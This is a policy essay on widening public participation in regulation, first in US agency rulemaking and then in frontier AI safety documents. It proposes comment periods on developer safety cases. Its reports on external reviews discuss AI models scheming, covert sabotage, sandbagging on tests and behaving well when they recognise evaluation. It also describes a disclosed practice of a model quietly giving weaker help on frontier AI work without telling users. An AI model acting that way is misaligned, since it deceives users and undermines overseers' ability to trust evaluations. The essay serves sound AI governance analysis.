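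A public advocate argues on people's behalf. Most American states have an office that represents household customers when utilities ask to raise prices. The Small Business Administration has an advocate for small firms in federal rulemaking, but Congress rejected a general consumer agency in the late 1970s despite strong support from the Carter administration. A permanent advocate can read a whole docket and learn which objections work. But the politicians who appoint the advocate and set the budget can weaken the office. The advocate also has to choose whom to represent when some residents want a factory closed and others work there.

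The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has tried a more modest approach. Congress authorised an Office of Public Participation there in 1978, but the commission opened it only in 2021. The office explains proceedings and helps people take part, but doesn't argue their case. It may bring in people who would otherwise have missed a deadline or filed in the wrong place, but they still have to find their own engineer to dispute a pipeline's safety. There is little evidence on whether the office's help has changed decisions.

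### Making dockets readable

Two American laws from 2023 limit the length of certain agency documents. One caps most environmental impact statements at 150 pages and unusually complex ones at 300. Appendices don't count, so an agency can meet the cap by moving analysis into them. The other law requires agencies to post online a plain-language summary of each proposed rule, in no more than 100 words. That is enough to tell workers that a solvent limit may change, but probably not to explain which study the change depends on.

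Comments have no similar general cap. To reduce information capture, Wagner would make those who supply information more responsible for making it understandable. An agency could require each long comment to open with a one-page summary of the changes it seeks and its main evidence. At three minutes a page, an official could read summaries of 481 comments, the number on the EPA rule described earlier, in about 24 hours.

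A strict page limit is riskier. It could stop commenters from preserving a valid objection for court, and judges might decide that it denied them a fair chance to comment. A company could also split one long comment among its subsidiaries and trade associations. Exempting raw data and requiring summaries would avoid some of these problems. Wagner's diagnosis also suggests that courts could treat an unreadable preamble as a defect, because the law requires a concise one. These ideas are largely untested in rulemaking.

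### Involving people earlier

In the air toxics study, industry had far more contact with the EPA before each proposal than public interest groups did. Fois (2024), writing to the White House as chair of the Administrative Conference, suggested that agencies reach others through listening sessions, focus groups, requests for information and outreach aimed at people who know the subject but rarely comment. The Conference recommends starting as early as feasible, even while an agency is still choosing which problems to tackle. Online meetings save people travel costs but can exclude those without good internet access or fluent English.

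Early outreach can also make participation more unequal. A 1996 law requires the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency to consult small businesses before proposing certain rules that would affect many of them. It does not require an equivalent meeting with workers or neighbours.

The White House publishes lists of its meetings with outsiders about rules under review, which is partly why researchers have been able to study lobbying there. If an agency published a similar log of its conversations with outsiders before proposing a rule, a union could see that officials had met a manufacturer nine times and ask for its own meeting. The union would still need money for a chemist, and some officials might avoid useful conversations if they had to disclose every one.

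### Hearing from people who do not write in

A random survey is much better evidence of public values than a large volume of comments. A sample of 1,000 people normally measures opinion to within about three percentage points, regardless of how many emails a campaign generates. But respondents may never have thought about the subject, and a slanted question can produce the answer the agency wants. Federal agencies also generally need White House approval to ask ten or more people the same questions.

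Citizen panels give a smaller group time to learn. In 2002 NICE, which advises on which treatments Britain's health service should fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The council heard from experts and discussed questions such as whether a patient's age should affect priorities. Its reports informed NICE's published principles on social value judgments. A panel like this could advise on how large a safety margin should be, but would be poor at finding an error in a toxicology study. The organisers can also steer it through their choice of questions and experts.

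Regulation Room, a website run by researchers at Cornell University, tried to improve ordinary people's comments on proposals open for public comment. Its team divided each proposal into topics and explained them in plain language. Trained moderators asked commenters for reasons and details, and the team sent the agency a summary of the discussion. The first project, in 2010, concerned a ban on texting by truck and bus drivers.

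The researchers argued that newcomers could contribute "situated knowledge", meaning what they knew from their own lives about how a rule would work in practice. The Department of Transportation discussed the site's comments in the preamble to its rule on airline passengers' rights, though this is weak evidence that they influenced the rule. The method depended on skilled moderators and active publicity, so an agency could not copy it just by putting a discussion page online. People still chose whether to take part, and a summary could leave out a good point.

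### What remains of the 2021–2024 measures

The American measures that Congress wrote into law have lasted better than those ordered by President Biden. He made wider participation official policy in January 2021 and expanded on it by executive order in April 2023, telling agencies to consult affected communities when planning rules and to make petitioning easier. As Holm and Goodwin record, President Trump revoked the policy and the order in January 2025, along with an order on racial equity that had encouraged similar work. Agencies now have much less reason to follow a July 2023 White House memo on early outreach, because it partly carried out the revoked policy. The EPA's 2024 engagement policy is also vulnerable because it is only internal guidance.

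The 100-word summaries and the limits on impact statements are statutory, so a president cannot revoke them. FERC's office also has a basis in statute. The White House meeting lists come from a 1993 order that the revocations left in place. The Administrative Conference's advice still stands but is not binding.

### Bagley's case against more procedure

Bagley warned in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that reformers who want stronger protection often defend rules that prevent it. Opponents of regulation have long tried to slow agencies by adding hearings, analyses and opportunities to sue. He argued that if more procedure weakens a protective agency, removing some might strengthen it. He also thought that procedures could worsen the capture they were meant to prevent, because groups with money and lawyers can handle each extra step more easily.

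In an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Bagley also argued that public trust depends more on whether an agency works well than on its procedures. He cited a 69 percent favourability rating for the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates without notice and comment. That is a fair reply to the claim that agencies need procedure to be trusted, but a popular agency can still make a scientific mistake.

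If a rule would prevent 40 deaths a year, delaying it three months for extra outreach would result in about ten deaths that the rule would have prevented. If the outreach makes the rule 5 percent more effective, the rule would save two more people a year, so it would take five years to make up for the delay.

Defenders of procedure can point out that procedure also slows agencies that want to remove protections. Bagley anticipated this objection in 2019 and replied that "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not." That reply is less reassuring now that agencies have repealed rules without public comment since 2025, because people can be harmed before the next president takes office.

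Bagley's objection also applies to some remedies more than others. A new duty that companies can enforce in court gives them another way to delay a rule. A grant to a residents' group gives them much less to sue over, and a one-page summary may save officials time. Bagley does not oppose procedures that agencies adopt voluntarily to organise their own work, and these could include early outreach. He objects to a 2018 proposal by three law professors to make agencies disclose all private contacts about rules, because he thinks it would needlessly hold agencies back.

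### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Barrier | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Participant funding | Lack of money | Fairly good that it brings groups in and gets them heard; weak that it changes decisions |
| Technical assistance grants | Lack of expertise | Weak; long use, but little measurement of results |
| Public advocates | Lack of money and expertise | Weak for safety findings; most experience concerns utility prices |
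| FERC's Office of Public Participation | Lack of expertise | Very weak so far |
| Page limits and compulsory summaries | Unreadable dockets | Very weak; largely untested on comments |
| Outreach before a proposal | Late involvement | Good that early contact matters; weak that outreach balances it |
| Logs of private meetings | Late involvement | Good for revealing unequal access; weak for correcting it |
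| Random surveys | Unrepresentative input | Strong for measuring opinion; no help with technical errors |
| Citizen panels | Unrepresentative input | Some evidence on value judgments; weak for safety findings |
| Regulation Room | Lack of expertise and unrepresentative input | Some evidence of better comments from newcomers; weak on final rules |

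## How outsiders can challenge frontier AI safety documents now

Funding and plain-language summaries help only if an agency is taking comments. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly make their own safety findings and release decisions. An outsider who thinks a finding is wrong can publish a critique, complain to a state official or accept an invitation to review. But there is no docket for these objections, and the developer usually doesn't have to reply.

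### What developers publish

| Document | What it contains | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results and safeguards for a new model | With the release |
| Risk report | The developer's overall assessment of the risks from its models | At Anthropic, every three to six months |
| Safety framework | The developer's policy on which risks it looks for and how it will respond | Independently of any release; the developer can revise it |
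| Safety case | A full argument that a model is safe enough | Occasionally, with no set timetable |

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets the timetable for the company's risk reports. Each report covers Anthropic's public models, and some that it uses only internally, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, so readers are mostly assessing models already in use. Even when a model is released, the documents about it may be incomplete. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the card was out by 6 February, while a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model followed on 10 February.

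Outsiders may not know that an internal model exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's August report revealed a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and meant only for internal use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed.

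Anthropic may redact passages to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It discloses each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

Safety frameworks are hard to challenge because many promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. But phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard for critics to show that a company broke a promise.

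### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must cover internal use of models. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it is unclear what counts as a single violation. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use. The public can report serious safety incidents to that office, but only the state attorney general can sue for the fines.

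New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories send their frameworks and their reports on individual models to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

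None of these rules gives the public a right to comment on a developer's document or to receive an answer. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that would create such a right.

An outsider can still accuse a developer of breaking its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, although it acknowledged in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence of this. Its framework called for special protection against such models acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. If a developer can settle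 such ambiguities in its own favour on the day it releases a model, its framework is a weak standard for outsiders to hold it to.

Questions raised in the press have even less force. In July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked in Fortune (2026) whether a model OpenAI was using internally had reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in its framework, and what safeguards would follow. OpenAI could ignore the question, whereas a federal agency would probably have to answer a comment like that if the answer could change a rule.

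### Six outsiders review DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked both abilities, and the argument would hold even if only one was missing.

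In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much outsiders could do with the published argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers found that the main claim was broader than the argument. In a diagram in its paper, DeepMind states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly covers harm through scheming. DeepMind also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, including more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in losses.

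The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. DeepMind had inferred from this that an AI under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertions. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

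Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both cases were also accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would have escaped notice. But the CrowdStrike case suggests that one bad change can do severe damage once it passes the usual checks. A model that writes code might need only enough stealth to get one change approved.

Nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one puzzle, and the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. The tests also mainly examined the model by itself, but in real use it might have tools, memory and instructions that provide the awareness it seemed to lack. The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini couldn't reliably do these particular tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities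 in practice.

Some of this work took little more than careful reading. The reviewers looked up the research DeepMind had cited and found that one paper also described ways for AI to go wrong without situational awareness, which DeepMind had not mentioned. At the start, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, those notes contained many of the objections the team later developed, so a few experienced readers could probably find the main weaknesses in much less than four person-months.

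The reviewers labeled ten of the 20 objections on their main list as ones DeepMind had already acknowledged, so the review contains somewhat less new material than its length suggests. But DeepMind had not explained why the risks it acknowledged were acceptable, which is a fair criticism of a document meant to justify a decision.

The reviewers also could not tell from the public text whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as exploratory research. If it was only research, their standards, borrowed from industries such as aviation, were probably too strict. They did not know what human oversight the model would have, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately done badly on the tests.

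The published review contains no reply from DeepMind. It also came out too late to affect the decision. It appeared in April 2026, nearly a year after the safety case, which DeepMind had meant to cover only the model's immediate successors over about four months.

### What reviewers with more access found

Anthropic has invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review several of its reports. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages hidden from the public and got responses to more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a draft of the review on 25 February and received a revised risk report on 3 March. It then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

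METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Its main doubt was whether the model had behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. The hidden passages had little effect on METR's conclusions, and METR thought the public would not have learned much more about the risk from reading them.

Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable of covert sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report.

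The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to Anthropic's report, none of them believed it met that threshold.

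An outsider could have questioned the survey result using Anthropic's system card, which disclosed that five of the 16 employees had given less reassuring answers before the company followed up with them. But METR learned from the correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the word "none" was inaccurate. It also saw that the lowest probability option on the form was "<50% chance". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would have looked just as reassuring.

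METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on this evidence alone. It still accepted the report's conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research since its release.

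Both METR and the DeepMind reviewers found conclusions that were stronger than the evidence supported. METR's access let it check the facts behind Anthropic's summaries and get the text changed. Even with that access, METR did not publish the second review until May, about three months after the model's release.

The access also came on terms that allowed Anthropic to veto either review, and METR reworded one minor point in the first to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to limit Anthropic to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic's July 2026 policy moves toward this by letting external reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

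The "Public comments" heading in the same policy refers to the invited reviewer's published report. Anthropic must arrange a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

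Other developers have begun to give similar access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally.

### When uninvited critics get results

It is hard to find a clear case in which an uninvited critic led a developer to correct a technical finding. But Mowshowitz's critique of Anthropic's 186-page August risk report shows that a determined reader can still challenge a developer's reasoning. Anthropic argued in part that its monitoring would catch a seriously misbehaving model. He replied that the company had failed to notice an evaluation in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He also found several of the report's claims hard to judge from outside.

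Developers do correct their documents, but readers may not learn what prompted the changes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and revised it the next day. The company removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. The changelog does not identify who spotted the errors.

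The best-documented success concerned a safeguard that Anthropic had disclosed in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reported that a reader named Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage in June 2026. Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't.

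Willison (2026) noted that by 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. The critics needed no private data, because the system card described the practice they objected to. They also had unusual leverage, since customers don't want a product that secretly works less well. Someone who finds a statistical mistake in a biological risk assessment would probably find it harder to get the company's attention.

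## Whether and how to open AI safety cases to public comment

People who want outside checks on frontier AI mostly propose expert review. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for a public comment period. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies assess risks before large training runs, perhaps with feedback from independent assessors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies.

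One of the closest things to a proposal for public comment is a paragraph in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers see "substantial value in enabling some form of open review", even if some of the evidence has to stay confidential. They don't say whether the developer would have to reply. Few people seem to have argued directly against public comment either, so the case on each side has to rely largely on arguments about transparency, audits and safety cases in general.

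### The case for comment

A safety case for a frontier model can depend on virology, network security and how well a company supervises its staff. DeepMind's reviewers challenged its premise about human oversight by citing the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures, both from software operations. An engineer who had managed updates at a trading firm might have raised the same objection without knowing much about machine learning.

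Outsiders can also find mistakes in the tests. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that nobody should assume a developer's tests are rigorous without examining the methods, even if the developer acted in good faith. One of its examples is OpenAI's o3-mini. When the research group Epoch AI ran the model on a mathematics benchmark, its results differed substantially from OpenAI's. Epoch could do this because the model was already public. Before a release, most commenters would have only the safety case's text, though the reviews of DeepMind's and Anthropic's documents found serious weaknesses that were visible in the text.

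A docket would also record which objections a developer had seen and failed to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's view that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. A dated objection in the docket could help an injured person show that the company knew about the problem. A critical blog post is weaker evidence because the company can say nobody there read it.

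The legitimacy argument for public comment is that AI developers take risks with other people's lives. MIRI (2024), a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, told the US Commerce Department that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on "the non-consenting public". DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. But Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that DeepMind had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable, and scored its framework 10 percent on that criterion.

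Public comment would only partly fix this. Few people will read a 186-page risk report, and those who do won't be typical of society. A survey of a random sample or a citizen panel would give better evidence of which risks people accept. Finding errors is a stronger reason for public comment, because one reader who is right is enough.

### Objections and replies

**Hazardous and proprietary details.** Publishing a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone build a weapon, and publishing how the developer trained the model could help competitors. Anthropic proposed a transparency law in 2025 that would let companies redact trade secrets and anything that would compromise public safety or a model's security, as long as they identified and justified each redaction. DeepMind's reviewers also propose that developers explain what part the withheld evidence plays in the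 argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

Redacting dangerous details works well when the dispute is about a model's motives or a company's monitoring. METR found that the redacted passages in one Anthropic report had little effect on its conclusions. Redaction works much less well for biological weapons, because a virologist may need the dangerous details to judge the test. Comments can be dangerous too, since showing that a safeguard doesn't work may require explaining how to defeat it. Somebody would have to screen comments before posting them and provide a private channel for such reports.

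One objection to public comment is that a developer may replace a model before anyone finishes reviewing it. The Center for Democracy & Technology points out that developers increasingly release frequent small updates. Each update may be too small to deserve its own system card, but together they can change a model considerably. Commenters can work faster than DeepMind's reviewers did, and they can comment on frameworks that apply to many models. But if nothing holds a release back, this objection to comment before release has no adequate reply.

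One objection to public comment is that few qualified people would take part. Britain's UK HPR1000 reactor drew only 73 comments in nearly four years, and many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Still, a few good readers can be enough. If each reader has a 15 percent chance of noticing a particular error and they read independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 56 percent with five readers and 96 percent with 20. People with the same training tend to miss the same things, so it helps to have readers with different backgrounds as well as more of them. DeepMind's six reviewers all had strong technical backgrounds, but some had never worked on a safety case, so useful readers aren't limited to the small group of specialists. Paying people to read safety cases seems to answer this objection.

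To handle a flood of AI-written comments, the developer could require each commenter to name the claim they dispute and explain how correcting it would change the conclusion. If 2,000 objections remained after staff removed duplicates, assessing them at ten minutes each would take eight people about a week (333 hours), which a company that trains frontier models can afford.

One difficulty is specific to AI. Many commenters would probably use a developer's own models to look for flaws in its safety case. If those models all tend to miss some kind of risk, the comments will miss it too.

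Nobody can make a developer answer public comments on its safety case. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. That regulator would normally have to put its own rules through notice and comment. A decision about one model would probably not count as a rule, so the public might have no say in it unless the law provided for one.

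Until then, a developer could promise in its safety framework to answer significant objections. California might be able to enforce that promise under SB 53, but the developer could drop it when it next revised the framework, so for now this objection has no adequate reply.

**There is no established way to judge a safety case.** Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that we don't know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover concludes that decisions about safety cases will be unprincipled, and that companies under pressure to continue may do so dangerously with "a stamp of approval". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also calls methods for building these cases nascent, and asks how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk more consistently.

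Public comment can't supply the missing science, and a company could advertise the 400 comments it received as proof of scrutiny. But published objections would make it harder to pass off a weak argument as a settled one. They would also help outsiders notice if the judge treated companies differently, which is another of Westover's worries. If an objection can never delay a release, Westover is probably right about the stamp of approval.

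**Criticism may lead developers to publish less.** DeepMind's reviewers worried that their own work could have this effect. A legal duty to publish could address this, but the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that compulsory disclosure may face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment.

### The design choices

A safety case is the best document to open to comment, because commenters can dispute its claims, arguments and evidence one at a time. A case for a single model can miss company-wide risks, such as theft of the company's methods, so the docket should also include the company's latest risk report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) recommends that companies disclose information on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance for models they use internally. DeepMind's reviewers did not have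 enough information on usage.

Commenters need more than a rating such as "low" or "medium". They need a redacted version of the safety case with enough scientific detail to criticise and repeat the tests. The developer should leave the text unchanged while comments are open. If it later changes a figure or claim that the conclusion depends on, commenters should get a few more days to respond. Commenters on the British reactor assessment did not get this extra time.

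The best time for comment is after testing but before the company uses the model widely, either internally or in products. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would not guarantee this period. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers could publish their transparency reports when they deployed a model. Developers could also invite comments on their test plans while a model is training, as Europe's food safety authority does with some planned studies. This would add no delay, and before anyone ran a test, a biologist could point out that it was too easy.

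Three weeks is probably the shortest comment period worth having. The review of DeepMind's safety case took roughly 84 working days of effort. Six people working full-time could do that much in 14 working days if they completed most of the steps in parallel.

Anyone should be able to comment anonymously. A developer's employees may know that their colleagues rushed a test, and they could lose their jobs for saying so under their own names. Comments from competitors are more of a problem, because a company would benefit from an objection that kept a rival's model out of use, much as brand-name drug makers have benefited from petitions against generics. Rivals should have to disclose their interest, but anonymity makes that rule easy to evade. Letting the judge immediately reject objections that contain no valid technical point would also help.

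The developer should answer first, because it made the claim and has the data. It should number the significant objections and reply to each one in public. When California's working group on frontier AI asked for feedback on a draft in spring 2025, it instead promised to combine the responses without publishing or attributing individual ones, according to the form reproduced in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). That may encourage candour, but outsiders can't check whether the group dealt with a particular objection unless the commenter publishes it, as the Center for Democracy & Technology did.

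Somebody other than the developer should then judge the answers. An auditor may have the expertise but depend on developers for business, while a government agency has more authority but may be short of staff. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the current state of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable, but would still rather give the government power to block models than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. A government body that hires outside specialists and publishes its reasons seems the least bad choice.

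The last choice is what the company must do if an objection stands. A minor error might need only a correction. If the objection undermines a claim on which the safety finding depends, the company should have to repair the argument, restrict the model's use or keep waiting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises a weaker arrangement in a framework OpenAI proposed. A government evaluator would test each model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Such a deadline gives developers a reason to write long, complicated answers, though rivals would have a reason to do the same with their objections if the model had to wait until the evaluator finished.

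### Fitting comments into a waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged companies to slow down and "make wise use of the time we gain". Public comment could be one use of it. In a follow-up essay in November 2026, he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the wait starts after training and covers internal AI research. It would not by itself stop a company from selling the model in the meantime.

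Suppose a three-month review, like the one of DeepMind's safety case, began on day 16 of the wait, once the developer had published its case. It would end around day 106, which is 46 days too late for a 60-day wait and 16 days too late for a 90-day one. A faster schedule might look like this:

| Step | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finishes its tests and publishes a redacted safety case | Days 1–15 | Days 1–15 |
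| Anyone may comment | Days 16–36 | Days 16–50 |
| Developer answers significant objections | Days 37–46 | Days 51–64 |
| Government body judges the answers | Days 47–56 | Days 65–76 |
| Developer revises the case, or the body extends the wait | Days 57–60 | Days 77–90 |

Six volunteers who each gave one day a week could put in 18 working days during the shorter comment period, about a fifth of what DeepMind's reviewers spent, and 30 during the longer one. The same six would have enough time for the whole review if they were paid to work full-time for three weeks, so paying reviewers would add more scrutiny than extending the comment period by a month.

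The schedule may allow too little time for testing. If the developer took 30 days to publish its case, the 60-day version would leave six days for comments. The 60-day version also leaves only four days at the end, too few to repair a serious flaw. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and a serious objection that the developer hadn't answered would be a good reason to do so.

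Anthropic's current voluntary commitment is too short to allow for public comment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise that the company will not use a new frontier model in research on improving future models for the first 14 days after training. Under the schedule above, the safety case would not yet be public when those 14 days end.

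If a company already has to wait, taking comments during that period need not add any delay, but extending the period would. Gould and Bostock estimate, using a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. In that range, each extra day of waiting adds about two days of delay. People who want AI to slow down would welcome the added delay, but it also gives developers a strong reason to resist any rule that lets a public objection lengthen the wait.

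### Three forms of comment

It is easiest to start with public comment on frameworks and standards. DeepMind says it will update its framework at least once a year, so a 60-day comment period on each revision need not delay any model. In 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for views on models with publicly available weights (the numbers that define a trained model), MIRI used its response to question Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. It asked whether their tests measured a model's full capabilities, whether the test tasks were good proxies for dangerous abilities, and whether the companies had covered every way a model could cause unacceptable harm.

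Two years later, DeepMind's reviewers raised the same doubt about proxy tasks in another company's safety case. A good objection to a standard can therefore improve many cases at once. But it can't reveal mistakes in how a company applies the standard, such as Anthropic's inaccurate summary of its survey of 16 employees.

Comment on a redacted case before release can catch that kind of mistake in time to act on it. It is most valuable when a developer plans to publish a model's weights because, as MIRI pointed out, nobody can take them back. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it later. This form of comment is also the most demanding because it needs a waiting period, a judge and reviewers who can start at short notice.

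Keeping comment open after a model's release delays nothing and covers small updates as well as new models. Commenters can test the model themselves and report what happens when people use it. But by the time they comment, the model may already have caused harm or be helping to build its successor. A developer also has little incentive to answer questions about a model it is about to retire.

It would make sense to begin with frameworks and standing comment, which don't require a waiting period. Developers could reserve comment before release for models that are much more capable than their predecessors or whose weights they intend to publish. Each form can fail in ways that outsiders could observe:

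| Form | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| Framework or standard | The same objection comes back every year without an answer. Revisions change the wording but never a threshold or a test. The company makes its important changes between comment periods. |
| Redacted case before release | The company fixes a release date before comments close. Redactions cover the figures behind the main conclusion. Later reviewers find an error that a commenter had already reported. No objection ever changes a case or delays a model. |
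| Standing comment after release | The backlog of unanswered objections keeps growing. The company closes objections because a newer model is out. An incident occurs that an open objection had warned about. |

A short run of unchanged safety cases is weak evidence that the comment process is failing. If one case in five deserved a change and the process caught every one, ten cases in a row would pass unchanged about 11 percent of the time, and 20 in a row about 1 percent of the time.
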